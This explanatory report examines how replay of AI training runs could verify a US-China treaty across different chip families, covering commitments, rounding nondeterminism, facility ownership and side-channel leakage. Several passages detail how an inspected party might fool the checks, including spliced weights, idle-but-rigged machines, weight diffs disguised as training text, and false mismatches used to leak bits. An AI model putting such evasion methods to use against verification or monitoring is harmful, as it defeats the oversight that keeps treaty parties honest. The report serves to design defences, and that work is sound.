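# Replaying AI training runs for a treaty when the parties use different chips

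## Replay verification and why the chip matters

Replay verification checks a developer's claims about how it trained an AI model. The developer declares how the training went, and an outside body reruns some stretches of it from the recorded starting points and compares its results with the declared ones. The state or company that makes the declaration is the inspected party, and the body that checks it is the inspector; technical papers call them the prover and the verifier. A government could use the method to regulate its own companies. Two rival states that have signed a treaty on AI could also use it if they do not trust each other's declarations, which is the harder case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) addresses that case by examining how the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance.

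An outsider can see very little of a training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so counting the chips in a building reveals almost nothing about which is happening. The rules that Shavit considers concern the run itself: the total amount of computation, whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks, what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning (training by reward), and how well the finished model scores on agreed tests. The inspected party could report false values for most of these, and replay is a way to catch it.

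### The protocol

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, accelerators (chips for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend) process a batch of data and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the model's error. A program called the optimiser then adjusts the weights in that direction. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Each step depends only on the weights and the optimiser's running averages from the previous step, the batch, the code and its settings, and the seeds of any random numbers. Anyone who has all of these can repeat the step.

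The inspected party keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimiser state saved at regular intervals during training. Developers save these anyway so that they don't lose the run if hardware fails. The inspected party also keeps the training data in the order they were used, together with the code and settings. Shavit calls the whole record the training transcript.

The inspected party must then fix this record without showing it to anyone, which it does using commitments. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to a set of weights. If an outsider might guess a file's contents, as with a batch of public text, the party adds secret random digits before hashing so that the outsider can't hash the guess and check for a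 match. The party can hash the hashes of all the checkpoints and batches in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains. Handing over that string commits the party to the whole record. To open one checkpoint out of 1,024 later, it needs to show only that checkpoint and the ten neighbouring hashes on the path to the final string.

The inspector picks which segments to check only after the party has made its commitment, because a party that knew the choice beforehand could compute those segments honestly and forge the rest. A segment is the stretch between one checkpoint and the next. A replay facility, meaning the secured machines and staff that carry out the check, loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and confirms that its hash matches the commitment. It does the same for the data, then runs the steps to produce its own version of the next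 checkpoint. If the two versions are bit-exact, meaning identical in every binary digit, their hashes are identical too, so the inspector can learn that the results match without learning anything else about the model. Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, so the run forms a chain. The inspector also checks that the first checkpoint follows from a declared random start and that the last is the model the party actually uses.

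If the inspected party has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspector replays n at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the segments are false, 100 replays have about a 63% chance of hitting one, and 300 replays have about a 95% chance. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 replays require 3% of the original computation. Shavit models the inspected party as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. A high enough chance of exposure deters such a party, so the inspector does not need certainty.

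Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single splice, though. Suppose a party trained its model on forbidden data somewhere else and inserted the resulting weights into the record at one point. Only one segment in 10,000 would then be false, and the same 300 replays would find it 3% of the time. The facility should therefore also measure how far the weights move between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which takes little compute, and replay the segments with unusually large changes. A party could avoid such outliers by spreading the change over many segments, but random sampling could then find the forgery.

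Rerunning training as a form of proof predates the treaty proposals. In 2021 Jia and colleagues described proof-of-learning, which would let a developer show that it had done the work of training a model, for instance when two parties both claimed to own it. Shavit adapted the idea to rules between states. Firmware on each chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, so that an inspector who examined a random sample of chips could demand a transcript that accounts for every snapshot. Chip-making countries would also track where the chips went. Without such additions, replay can confirm that a declared run happened as declared but cannot detect an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart address the same gap with compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier spot-checks the register by rerunning some of the work, and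 the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

Shavit also considered cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct, which would need no rerunning, but judged in 2023 that they were far too inefficient for the largest training runs.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The protocol assumes that the same inputs give the same outputs. This is true in exact arithmetic but may not be true on a chip, because a chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits and must round nearly every result to the closest number it can hold.

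The 16-bit format known as half precision shows this well, since its numbers are coarse enough to check by hand. Between one power of two and the next it has 1,024 evenly spaced values. From 32,768 to 65,536 the gap between neighbours is therefore 32, and the largest finite number in the format is 65,504. Now take the sum of 65504, −65504 and 1:

- (65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = **1**
- 65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = **0**

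In the second line, the exact value of −65504 + 1 is −65503, which the format can't represent. Its nearest values are −65504 and −65472, so the chip rounds to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, regrouping a sum can change its result in floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and very large numbers. Mathematicians say that floating-point addition is not associative.

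The effect also occurs with ordinary values. Between 1 and 2, adjacent half-precision numbers are 1/1024, or about 0.00098, apart. Adding 0.0004 to 1 gives 1 again, and adding another 0.0004 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, and 1 + 0.0008 rounds up to 1.00098. Training software commonly keeps its running sums in 32 bits, where the spacing between 1 and 2 is 1/8,388,608, so the discrepancies are much smaller but still occur.

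Which grouping a chip uses is mostly a matter of speed. Each entry in the product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of terms. To add them one at a time would leave most of the chip idle, so an accelerator deals the terms out to many adders at once and merges the partial sums afterwards. Four terms are enough to make the results diverge. Here they are 65504, 1, −65504 and 1, whose true sum is 2:

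| How the chip adds | Working, in half precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One term after another | 65504 + 1 → 65504; then − 65504 → 0; then + 1 | 1 |
| Neighbours in pairs, then the two partial sums | (65504 + 1 → 65504) + (−65504 + 1 → −65504) | 0 |
| Every other term in one lane, the rest in a second | (65504 − 65504 → 0) + (1 + 1 → 2) | 2 |

These chips can all work correctly and still give different results. The IEEE 754 standard, which governs floating-point arithmetic on most computers, specifies how a single addition rounds but leaves the order of a long sum to the hardware and the programmer. This reduction order depends on the number of adders, how the chip merges partial sums, and the kernel, the low-level program that carries out the operation. Engineers write kernels to suit one chip, so a kernel that is fast on an Nvidia GPU would be a poor fit for an Ascend. Chips also differ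 in smaller ways. Some round after multiplying and again after adding, while others round only once, after both steps.

The order of addition also affects results between chips. In a large run, thousands of accelerators each compute part of the gradient, and the network adds the parts together in an order that depends on the layout of the machines. Even a single chip can give different results from one day to the next if its kernel lets parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Matched hardware (replay chips of the same model as the originals, with the same software and layout) removes the differences in design, but the operator still has to fix several settings before two runs match bit for bit.

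### How a small difference grows

One might hope that errors in the eighth decimal place would stay there. Often they don't, because each step of training starts from the result of the one before. Take two copies of a run whose weights differ by a tiny amount d in some direction. Under the simplest training rule, which moves each weight against its gradient by a step size η, the difference after one more step is roughly

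$$d_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta h)\,d_t + r_t$$

where h is the curvature (how quickly the gradient changes in that direction) and r is whatever new rounding difference the step adds. Where ηh lies between 0 and 2 the old difference shrinks. Where the curvature is negative, or so strong that each step overshoots, the factor in brackets is larger than 1 in size and the difference compounds. A model with billions of weights has directions of many kinds. As an illustration, a factor of 1.01 per step comes to about 21,000 over a thousand steps, which carries a discrepancy from the eighth decimal place to the fourth.

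Rounding differences can also grow suddenly when a model has to choose between discrete options. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, and when two sub-networks have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is used. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes part of its own training material. If a rounding difference changes one word early in an answer, the rest of the answer can change too, and the two copies of the run then learn from different texts.

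Replay limits this drift, because each segment starts from a committed checkpoint and drift can build up only within that segment. But this doesn't help when the comparison must be exact. Two files that differ in one bit have unrelated hashes, so a single rounding difference in one step looks the same as a wholesale forgery. To judge whether two results are close, someone has to hold both sets of weights, measure the distance between them, and have decided beforehand how much distance to accept. The inspector can check a segment just by seeing whether two short strings match only if the arithmetic is bit-exact.

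### Two states, two kinds of chip

Exact comparison therefore favours identical chips, but rival states may not have the same ones, may not sell them to each other, and may not trust them if they do. A Chinese inspector who wants to replay an American run on matched hardware would usually need current Nvidia chips. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and that few orders had come in while China developed its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American inspector replaying a Chinese run would need Chinese accelerators and would have to believe that nobody had tampered with them. Someone must also own and guard the building that holds the chips and one side's most valuable weights.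 Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say its development has to begin early.

The alternative is to replay the run on a different chip family, meaning accelerators with a different design and software stack. The inspector can accept any mismatch below a set tolerance, at the risk of missing cheating that stays within it. Emulation, in which software reproduces the original chip's arithmetic bit for bit, allows an exact comparison but requires detailed knowledge of that chip and considerable extra computing. Both sides can also agree before training on a canonical arithmetic, a full specification that produces the same bits on every conforming chip, and accept any resulting slowdown. The main technical question for a treaty between the United States and China is how far any of these methods can replace matched hardware.

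### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither government's published account of the 2026 talks includes a duty to declare a training run or to let anyone replay it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to open the dialogue. In September, during Xi's visit to the United States, they agreed to hold the next exchange in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The incident channel was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA (2026), though Bessent expected the Shenzhen talks to work out ways to share methods of testing advanced systems. That is the closest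 any of this comes to verification, but testing a finished model does not check how it was trained. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

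## What a replay facility must match

If the United States and China did agree to replay each other's training runs, the most direct design would be a facility that copies part of the inspected party's own cluster. Buying the same chips is only the start. For two runs to agree in every bit, all of the following have to be the same:

| What must match | How it changes the bits |
|---|---|
| Chip model | The circuits that multiply matrices add up the products in an order that nobody can alter after manufacture |
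| Number format | The format decides where every result rounds |
| Split of the work across chips | Cutting a matrix into pieces breaks each long sum into different partial sums |
| Library, compiler and driver versions | A new version can choose a different kernel for the same operation |
| Custom kernels | Each has its own reduction order, and some let threads add in a random order |
| Batch composition | The shape of a batch affects the choice of kernel, and in training its contents determine the gradient |
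| Pattern of sums across the network | Chips that pass partial sums around a ring round at different points from chips that merge them in a tree |
| Restored state | Random seeds, the position in the data and the optimiser's counters all feed into the next step |

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) worked out most of these items by experiment for inference, which means running a finished model. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers training. It describes a debugging system, built with the Chinese company ByteDance, that compares two training runs bit by bit. Its builders had to hold these settings fixed before they could learn anything from a mismatch. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that settles disputes about model outputs by running the model again. The service also locks the GPU's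 clock speed and identifies the whole software environment by a hash.

The chip model matters most, since no software setting can make up for the wrong one. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPU from 2020 adds eight products at a time to a running total. It first lines the products up against the largest and drops any bits outside a 26-bit window. Other generations group the products differently. Separate circuits approximate functions such as exponentials, and Cankaya found that their results differed from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last binary place.

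Cards of the same model, however, are interchangeable. Cankaya compared A100s from two cloud companies, in different kinds of server, and got identical results. Nvidia switches off some cores on each chip, but it leaves the same number working on every H100 of a given type (132 of 144, for example), and every core adds in the same order. The facility can therefore use any fault-free cards of the same model instead of the ones that did the original work.

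### What altered the numbers and what did not

Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia GPUs in four number formats. Cankaya used vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common open-source programs for running models, without modifying them or switching on any deterministic settings. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Cankaya ran the same input repeatedly and measured the distance between the runs' output probabilities, and in some tests between their internal values. The distance was zero when the chip model, software versions, number format, kernels and split of each matrix were held fixed.

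Results varied between repeated runs only for a few models whose weights had been quantized to 4-bit or 8-bit integers. Qwen 3 8B gave the same results every time with one kernel and varying results with another. Cankaya traced the variation to atomic additions, which add numbers in an order that depends on which thread finishes first. These were the only source of real randomness in the experiments.

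Of the deliberate changes, the number format affected the results most, followed by the attention kernel (attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the others) and then the chip model. Batch size and the splitting of matrices across chips had smaller effects. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 shifted the internal values of Qwen 2.5 7B on an A100 by 1 to 5%, because the newer library chose different kernels. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, and Nvidia's release notes list no new A100 kernels for that update. A replay facility has to test even small updates, since it can't assume they are harmless.

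Cankaya placed successive layers of a model on one, two and four GPUs (pipeline parallelism) and saw no difference in the results. The number of other sequences in a batch affected the results, except when processing prompts longer than roughly 4,000 tokens, but their content never did.

Batch size also explains why chatbots seem random to their users. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab found that a server's answers vary even though every kernel in a language model's forward pass is deterministic. The company's explanation is that the batch size changes with the server's load. A training run mostly avoids this problem because the developer fixes the batches in advance.

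Each configuration produces its own repeatable rounding errors, so Cankaya proposes using them as a fingerprint. A party that declared H100s and used something else, or that secretly added extra sequences to a batch, would usually produce bits that don't match the replay. An exact match is therefore evidence for the declared hardware and software as well as for the weights. The fingerprint would miss the kinds of changes that didn't alter the bits in the experiments.

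### From inference to training

Cankaya tested only inference, on Nvidia chips, and training is harder to repeat. It adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient with its own kernels. FlashAttention-3, an open-source attention kernel, uses atomic additions on some of its backward code paths for the H100 generation. Matching the hardware doesn't solve this, because the inspected party couldn't reproduce its own result either. Deterministic substitutes exist, but the party has to choose them before the run begins, so a treaty would have to require them in advance.

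Even a careful developer can miss a bug that corrupts a training run. In a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs, a kernel in PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, corrupted a few numbers under rare patterns of text. The training loss first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by about 0.00001. Engineers spent five days looking for the cause without finding it. The bug appeared again around step 1,535 of a later run. It had been in PyTorch for seven years, and an honest developer who hit it would have failed a replay of the affected segment.

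Google has shown that the bitwise reproducibility a replay facility needs is achievable at scale on a company's own chips. Zhou and colleagues cite Google's 2022 language model PaLM, whose engineers could resume training from any checkpoint and get bitwise identical results. This required constraining the whole hardware and software stack, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a single library upgrade can undo such work.

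The way GPUs add up gradients across the network can change the results, which affects how large the facility has to be. Zhou and colleagues fix the algorithm and topology that NCCL, Nvidia's library for moving data between GPUs, uses for these sums. One mismatch they record came from a different network topology and took engineers three days to find by hand. In *Determinism and reproducibility*, AMD warns users of its training software that changing the number of GPUs, or how the work is split among them, can change the numbers even when everything else is fixed. Pipeline parallelism had no effect in Cankaya's inference tests, but AMD's warning covers it, so the cautious course for training is to copy the layout exactly.

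A replay facility smaller than the original cluster has a different layout. Suppose the original run used 20,000 chips for 90 days and the inspector wants to replay 3% of it. A full-size copy would finish in 2.7 days and then sit idle. A facility of 600 chips would need 90 days, and each chip would have to do the work of about 33 original chips, computing their shares one after another and adding them in the original order. This should in principle give the same bits, because the rounding depends on the order of the sum and not on which chip holds each piece. But the software must reproduce the original network's order of addition, and moving each share in and out of memory takes time. OpGuard includes a related mode for comparing runs that split their matrices differently.

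### The price of determinism

AMD describes its bitwise-deterministic mode as slower because it avoids some fast kernels and turns off the tuning that looks for the quickest ones. Most published figures for the slowdown from determinism are for inference. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. In one test, a task that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with these kernels, a slowdown of 61.5%, according to a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports cutting the slowdown to about 34% with LMSYS's own inference program. Cankaya estimates that the Thinking Machines approach loses about 20% of throughput, and also relays DeepSeek's claim about its own product that the deterministic kernels behind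 its V4 models add "minimal overhead".

These numbers probably overstate how much making a training run replayable would slow it down. Most of the slowdown comes from keeping results the same when the batch size changes, which a replay facility doesn't need because the record gives it the batches. It needs fixed seeds, fixed kernel choices and a fixed pattern of sums, which Zhou and colleagues call lightweight and compatible with the main optimisations. On a 90-day run, a 34% slowdown would add a month, while 3% would add less than three days. None of these figures comes from timing a large training run with the deterministic settings on and then off, which is the comparison a negotiator would want.

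### Faults that look like cheating

Chips sometimes compute a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. ByteDance's system has caught 21 machines doing this, all of which had passed the chip vendors' health checks before the job started. In one case, a single flipped bit sent a token to the wrong group of sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, and tracing the fault by hand took 14 days. Adept, an AI start-up, hit a fault that its chips' memory-error counters had missed, and looked for the bad machine by running the same deterministic job on different machines. Google has reported that such events occur "every week or two" in its training, according to Lockwood's *silent data corruption*.

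Faults at that rate, if left uncorrected, would make some honest runs fail a treaty inspection. If a 90-day run had a fault every ten days, nine of its 10,000 segments would be wrong, and 300 random replays would hit at least one of them about 24% of the time. Google avoided this by replaying the affected steps itself and recalculating the weights, which leaves a clean record. A developer facing inspection would have good reason to do the same.

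When a segment fails, the facility should first run it again on different machines. If its own results agree, its hardware is probably sound and the error is in the original record. The first point where the facility's run differs from the original helps distinguish a fault from a forgery. A fault starts in one operation on one chip, whereas weights spliced in from another run differ everywhere at once. The size of the final mismatch doesn't show which occurred, since even one wrong bit can grow into a large mismatch over a segment. ByteDance's system finds the first difference by storing a short fingerprint of the data at each operation, and a party could log and commit such fingerprints during training. Sparse checks of this kind slowed ByteDance's jobs by about 1%, but fingerprinting every operation nearly doubled the running time.

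The facility can't reproduce a fault in the party's hardware, however. ByteDance once tried to repeat a failure from a 1,024-machine run using 512 machines, but the failure did not recur because the faulty machine was not among them. If the party blames a bad chip, it will need to have kept that chip for the inspector to test.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checks between rival states, calls the difficulty of telling cheating from malfunction the attribution problem. Inspection deters no one if a cheat can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, and the agreement soon falls apart if the inspector treats every malfunction as a breach. The draft proposes testing to learn the common false alarms, and agreeing beforehand on a sequence of increasingly full disclosures that ends in a finding of error or malice. That sequence would be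 at least as important to the treaty as the replay itself.

### Ten years of old machines

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and its Blackwell chips in 2024. At one generation every two years, a facility that had to replay any run from the past decade would hold about five generations of chips for the American side, with several models in each. It would hold perhaps as many for the Chinese side, assuming export rules let it buy them.

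Each generation of chip also needs spares, because manufacturers eventually stop making it. If 5% of the chips failed every year and no replacements were on sale, a facility would have to start with about 1,000 chips to have 600 working after ten years. It would need spare servers and network switches for the same reason.

The facility also needs the old software, including the operating system, driver, compiler and libraries. Developers often update these during a run, so the record must state which versions produced each segment. Storing the files is easy, but running them may be hard, since an old driver may need an old operating system, which may need a server of the same age. Vendors also stop supporting old chips. Nvidia's CUDA 13, released in 2025, dropped support for its Volta chips from 2017. Losing updates would matter little for replay, since they could change the bits, but the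 facility would also lose security fixes, spare parts and the engineers who knew the product. Keeping the machines off outside networks would limit the security risk.

A time limit on challenges would reduce the number of chip generations the facility has to keep. Alves and colleagues' service accepts a result as final once a fixed dispute window has closed. If a treaty gave the inspector two years after the end of a run to challenge it, the facility might need only the latest two or three generations from each side. But if evidence of cheating surfaced in the fifth year, the facility would no longer have matching hardware, and the inspector would have to rely on emulation.

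Much of the vendor's software is closed as well. Nvidia distributes its matrix library, cuBLAS, only in compiled form, without source code. The library picks a kernel for each matrix shape, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in its choices. On the H100 generation, it sometimes sends short inputs to a separate family of proprietary kernels. An inspector with matched hardware can run this software without understanding it, but can't read a kernel to confirm that it does only what it should, or rewrite it for another chip once the original chips wear out. Nvidia's CUDA licence also forbids reverse engineering the toolkit, so an inspector who did so would be in breach unless Nvidia or the treaty waived the term.

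The inspected party's custom kernels are trade secrets, but they could also hide extra computation, so the inspector would want the source code and the party would want to keep it on site. A workable agreement would also need the vendors' permission for a foreign inspectorate to run their software, and to keep running archived versions after support ends. That permission would need to be one that the vendors' home governments couldn't later order them to withdraw.

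## Who owns and runs the replay machines

Matched hardware lets an honest run pass its replay, but neither side has reason to believe the result unless it trusts whoever supplied and guards the machines. The inspector worries mostly about false matches, which clear forged segments. The inspected party worries about false mismatches, which make an honest party look like it cheated, and about theft, because the machines must hold the weights, data and code in readable form to rerun training.

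How exposed each side is depends on which of four arrangements they choose:

| Arrangement | Who could fake a match | Who could fake a mismatch | Where the weights go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected party's own cluster, with inspectors watching | The inspected party | Hardly anyone, since the party runs the machines | They stay on the party's machines |
| The inspected party's chips, in the inspectors' custody | The inspected party, through a flaw built in before the handover | The inspectors, through the servers and software around the chips | Onto machines that the inspectors guard |
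| The inspector's own chips | The inspected party, but only by breaking into the machines | The inspector | Onto a rival's machines |
| A joint or third-party facility | All the operators together, if every one of them must agree | The same | Onto machines that several parties guard |

### Watching the party's own cluster

The cheapest arrangement is to rerun the chosen segments on a few of the racks used for the original training. The hardware and software already match, no chips cross a border, and the weights stay where they were. Inspectors watch the run on site and check whether the hashes match.

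Inspectors can't see what the chips are doing. The inspected party controls the firmware, drivers and operating system, so what appears on screen proves little. If the party had spliced weights from a secret run into its record, it would still have the forged checkpoint, because it had to hash that file to commit to it. A rigged machine could idle for a plausible length of time and then copy the file out, and the hashes would match even though no training had happened.

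In untrusted replay, the inspector doesn't trust the machine and can check only what goes in, what comes out, and how much time, memory and power the machine uses in between. These checks still rule out the simple trick above. Before the run, the inspector can fill the machine's memory and drives with random data, then ask for random pieces of it back. A machine that answers correctly and quickly has no room left for a hidden file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* puts the time for this at tens of minutes for the working memory of a pod (a group of racks wired together) and hours for its drives.

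The inspectors can then measure how much data the party loads. Suppose a model has a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, plus two running averages of four bytes each for the optimiser, a checkpoint fills 10 terabytes. If a segment has 1,000 steps and each step uses 10 million tokens at four bytes a token, the training data add only 40 gigabytes. An honest replay therefore loads just over 10 terabytes. If the party loads 20 terabytes, it has probably loaded a second checkpoint.

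A careful forger could get around this by loading only the difference between the starting checkpoint and the forged one, since a change to a large model can be much smaller than the model. Common fine-tuning methods already store such changes in compact files. A party that planned ahead could choose a change that fits in 40 gigabytes and disguise it as training text. Time and power readings would reveal an idle machine, but the party can have it do pointless arithmetic at the right rate.

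A match on the party's own cluster shows that the party could produce the committed output from the committed inputs with roughly the declared amount of computing, but not that the declared program produced it. A government that regulates its own companies might accept this, since it can also question staff and seize equipment. A rival state has far fewer other ways to check.

Some chips can sign a certificate of the code and data they ran, which could in principle show inspectors what was run without their seeing it directly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mainly at the RAND research institute and drawing on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that present chips are secure enough for this between rivals. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features,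 and note that Nvidia's GPUs have no region reserved for security alone. An inspector would also have to trust the company that made the chip, which would be Nvidia for a Chinese inspector and might be Huawei for an American one.

### The party's chips in the inspectors' custody

Inspectors can prevent several of these tricks by moving a set of the party's chips into a room the inspectors control. Cankaya found that cards of the same model give the same results, so inspectors can take chips at random from racks in service rather than accept a set the party has picked.

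The inspector can then supply everything around the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using ordinary processors and network chips from a supply chain that the inspector trusts, and protecting the machines against known physical and digital attacks. They would also compare the party's chips with other kinds of chip on test cases that both can run. To save money, the inspector could copy single pods of the party's hardware.

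Faking a match is harder if the chips left the party's hands before the run began, because they can't contain weights that didn't exist yet. The forged answer would have to arrive with the replay data, which the party still supplies. A sabotaged chip might, for instance, treat the text that follows a rare pattern in the training data as a change to the weights. Picking chips at random doesn't help if a state has had the same flaw put into every chip its manufacturer makes.

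Baker and colleagues warn that hidden flaws in the party's chips could compromise the tests and defeat the purpose of outside checks. One remedy they propose is to have the party also convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware. A sabotaged chip could then deviate only slightly from the normal result without being detected, and not at all if the program is fully deterministic. But this remedy requires comparing results across chip families, which matched hardware was meant to avoid.

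The party takes on two new risks. The first is that a rival now holds its weights and chips, and the inspectors could take the chips apart to study them. The second is that the inspectors, who run the surrounding software, could create a false mismatch by altering one number. If the party disputes a mismatch, it can ask for a rerun on a different set of matched chips with both sides in the room, so a false accusation would hold up only if every rerun also showed a mismatch.

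### The inspector's own machines

In trusted replay, the inspector owns the chips and installed the software, so it knows which program they ran. It can confirm that the program was an ordinary training step, that the batch contained no forbidden text, and that nothing else ran alongside it. Untrusted replay shows at best that some program turned the inputs into the output.

Checking software can read the code and data inside the facility and report only the verdict, so no one on the inspector's side has to see them. But the software has to determine what the code does, and a party with something to hide could write its code to be obscure. Rice's theorem implies that no method can always decide what an arbitrary program does. A treaty could get round this by requiring declared runs to use only operations from a fixed, approved list. Some honest developers would then fail the check until they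 rewrote unusual code.

Owning the machines also helps the inspector account for the rest of the party's computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes an inspector that reruns declared work on its own cluster to measure how much energy the work should take, then compares that figure with the energy the monitored data centre used. Energy per operation varies with the chip, its firmware and its cooling, and the paper assumes that a gap of a few per cent remains even between chips of the same model. In a cluster of 20,000 chips, 3% of the energy is what 600 chips use, so a small hidden workload could go unnoticed.

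The inspected party has the most to lose, since its weights run on a rival's machines. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that splits control between the two sides. The inspector provides, guards and operates the chips and other equipment, so that it can believe the results. The inspected party supervises the work and controls everything that leaves. The design puts one room inside another. The party's people manage the outer room, where they can block stray cables and use a Faraday cage, a large metal enclosure, to block radio signals. They search the inspector's staff for storage devices on the way out and check that the monitors show only what they should. Someone might still take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues point out that the party already runs that risk in its own data centres.

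Baker and colleagues allow trusted chips to be either at the monitored data centre or elsewhere, but they work out this division of control for a separate location. For chips on the party's own site, they would have both sides vet the equipment's design, scan it and oversee its manufacture. They expect scanning and disclosure to be harder for full computing chips than for simple sensors.

The choice of country matters even more than the choice of building. If the cluster stood in the inspector's own country, nobody from the inspected party could tamper with it at night. But the weights would have to leave the party's territory, and the party's guards would work under a rival's laws. The system overview rules this out, because its design never lets confidential data leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. An inspector that puts its cluster inside the party's country has to worry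 about tampering, because the host controls the roads, the power supply and the police. The inspector would need its own guards and cameras, and tamper-evident seals on the machines. Nuclear inspectors already work under a similar arrangement, accompanied throughout by representatives of the host state. An American cluster in China would also have to comply with American export rules.

### How fast a secret can leak

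Even a guarded room lets out a little information. Electronics give off radio waves and vibrations, and their power draw changes with the work they do. Someone who controls the machine can turn any of these into a signal. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the speeds researchers have reached. Ordinary memory chips have sent 100,000 bits a second through 15 centimetres of concrete. Software alone has sent 1,000 bits a second over power lines by varying a processor's load.

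The same survey proposes metal enclosures, radio jammers, filters on power cables and surprise inspections. It estimates that these measures would limit covert traffic to a few kilobits a second, for less than 1% of the cost of the cluster they protect. The estimate is based on three weeks of reading and has not been tested in a real facility.

At 1 kilobit a second, stealing a large model is hopeless. For a trillion parameters at one byte each:

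$$\frac{10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{1{,}000 \text{ bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 250 \text{ years}$$

Compressing the weights sixteenfold would shorten the time needed to leak them to about 16 years, when the model would be of little use. Without shielding, leaking the uncompressed model would take two and a half years at 100,000 bits a second, the rate that got through concrete.

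A rate limit that keeps the weights safe for centuries does almost nothing to protect a developer's ideas. At the same 1 kilobit a second, a 500-character description of a new training method (4,000 bits) would leak in four seconds, and a list of 20 training settings at 32 bits each would leak in less than one second.

MIRI's figure was meant for monitored data centres, where the inspector worries that the owner will smuggle out the results of hidden work. A few kilobits a second is too slow to be much use for that. In a replay room, the likely danger is that the inspector's own machine will be used to steal the weights, code or training data, all of which it can access. The system overview therefore sets a far stricter standard for replay rooms and warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

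One way to meet that standard is to limit how much information leaves the room in total, instead of how fast it leaves. The room stays sealed during the replay, and afterwards the party releases only one answer, match or mismatch, at a time fixed in advance. That is one bit per segment, and the inspected party expects the answer to be "match" nearly every time.

A rigged machine could still send a message by reporting false mismatches, so the overview proposes allowing a fixed number of faults and treating any more as suspicious. It counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit, but the true figure can be higher because the choice of which segment to fail also carries information. If the treaty allowed up to three unexplained mismatches in 300 replays, there would be about 4.5 million ways to place them, enough to encode 22 bits. That could reveal a six-digit number, such as the number of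 chips in a secret cluster, but not a training method. Reruns on other machines would reduce the leak further by exposing the false mismatches.

### Shared and third-party facilities

If neither side will accept the other's machines, they can share a facility. Scher and Thiergart place their spot checks in a "mutually trusted data centre", defined as one that all parties are confident won't leak sensitive information about the workloads. The definition doesn't specify who owns the building. They also argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. This suggests that a shared facility could rely on guards and searches from both sides while better hardware is in development.

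Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), call for a mutually verified data centre, one that each side has examined for itself. Simple, single-purpose devices would go into many ordinary data centres, and the complicated computing would happen in the shared one, possibly at a neutral site. The design has to be strict because they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

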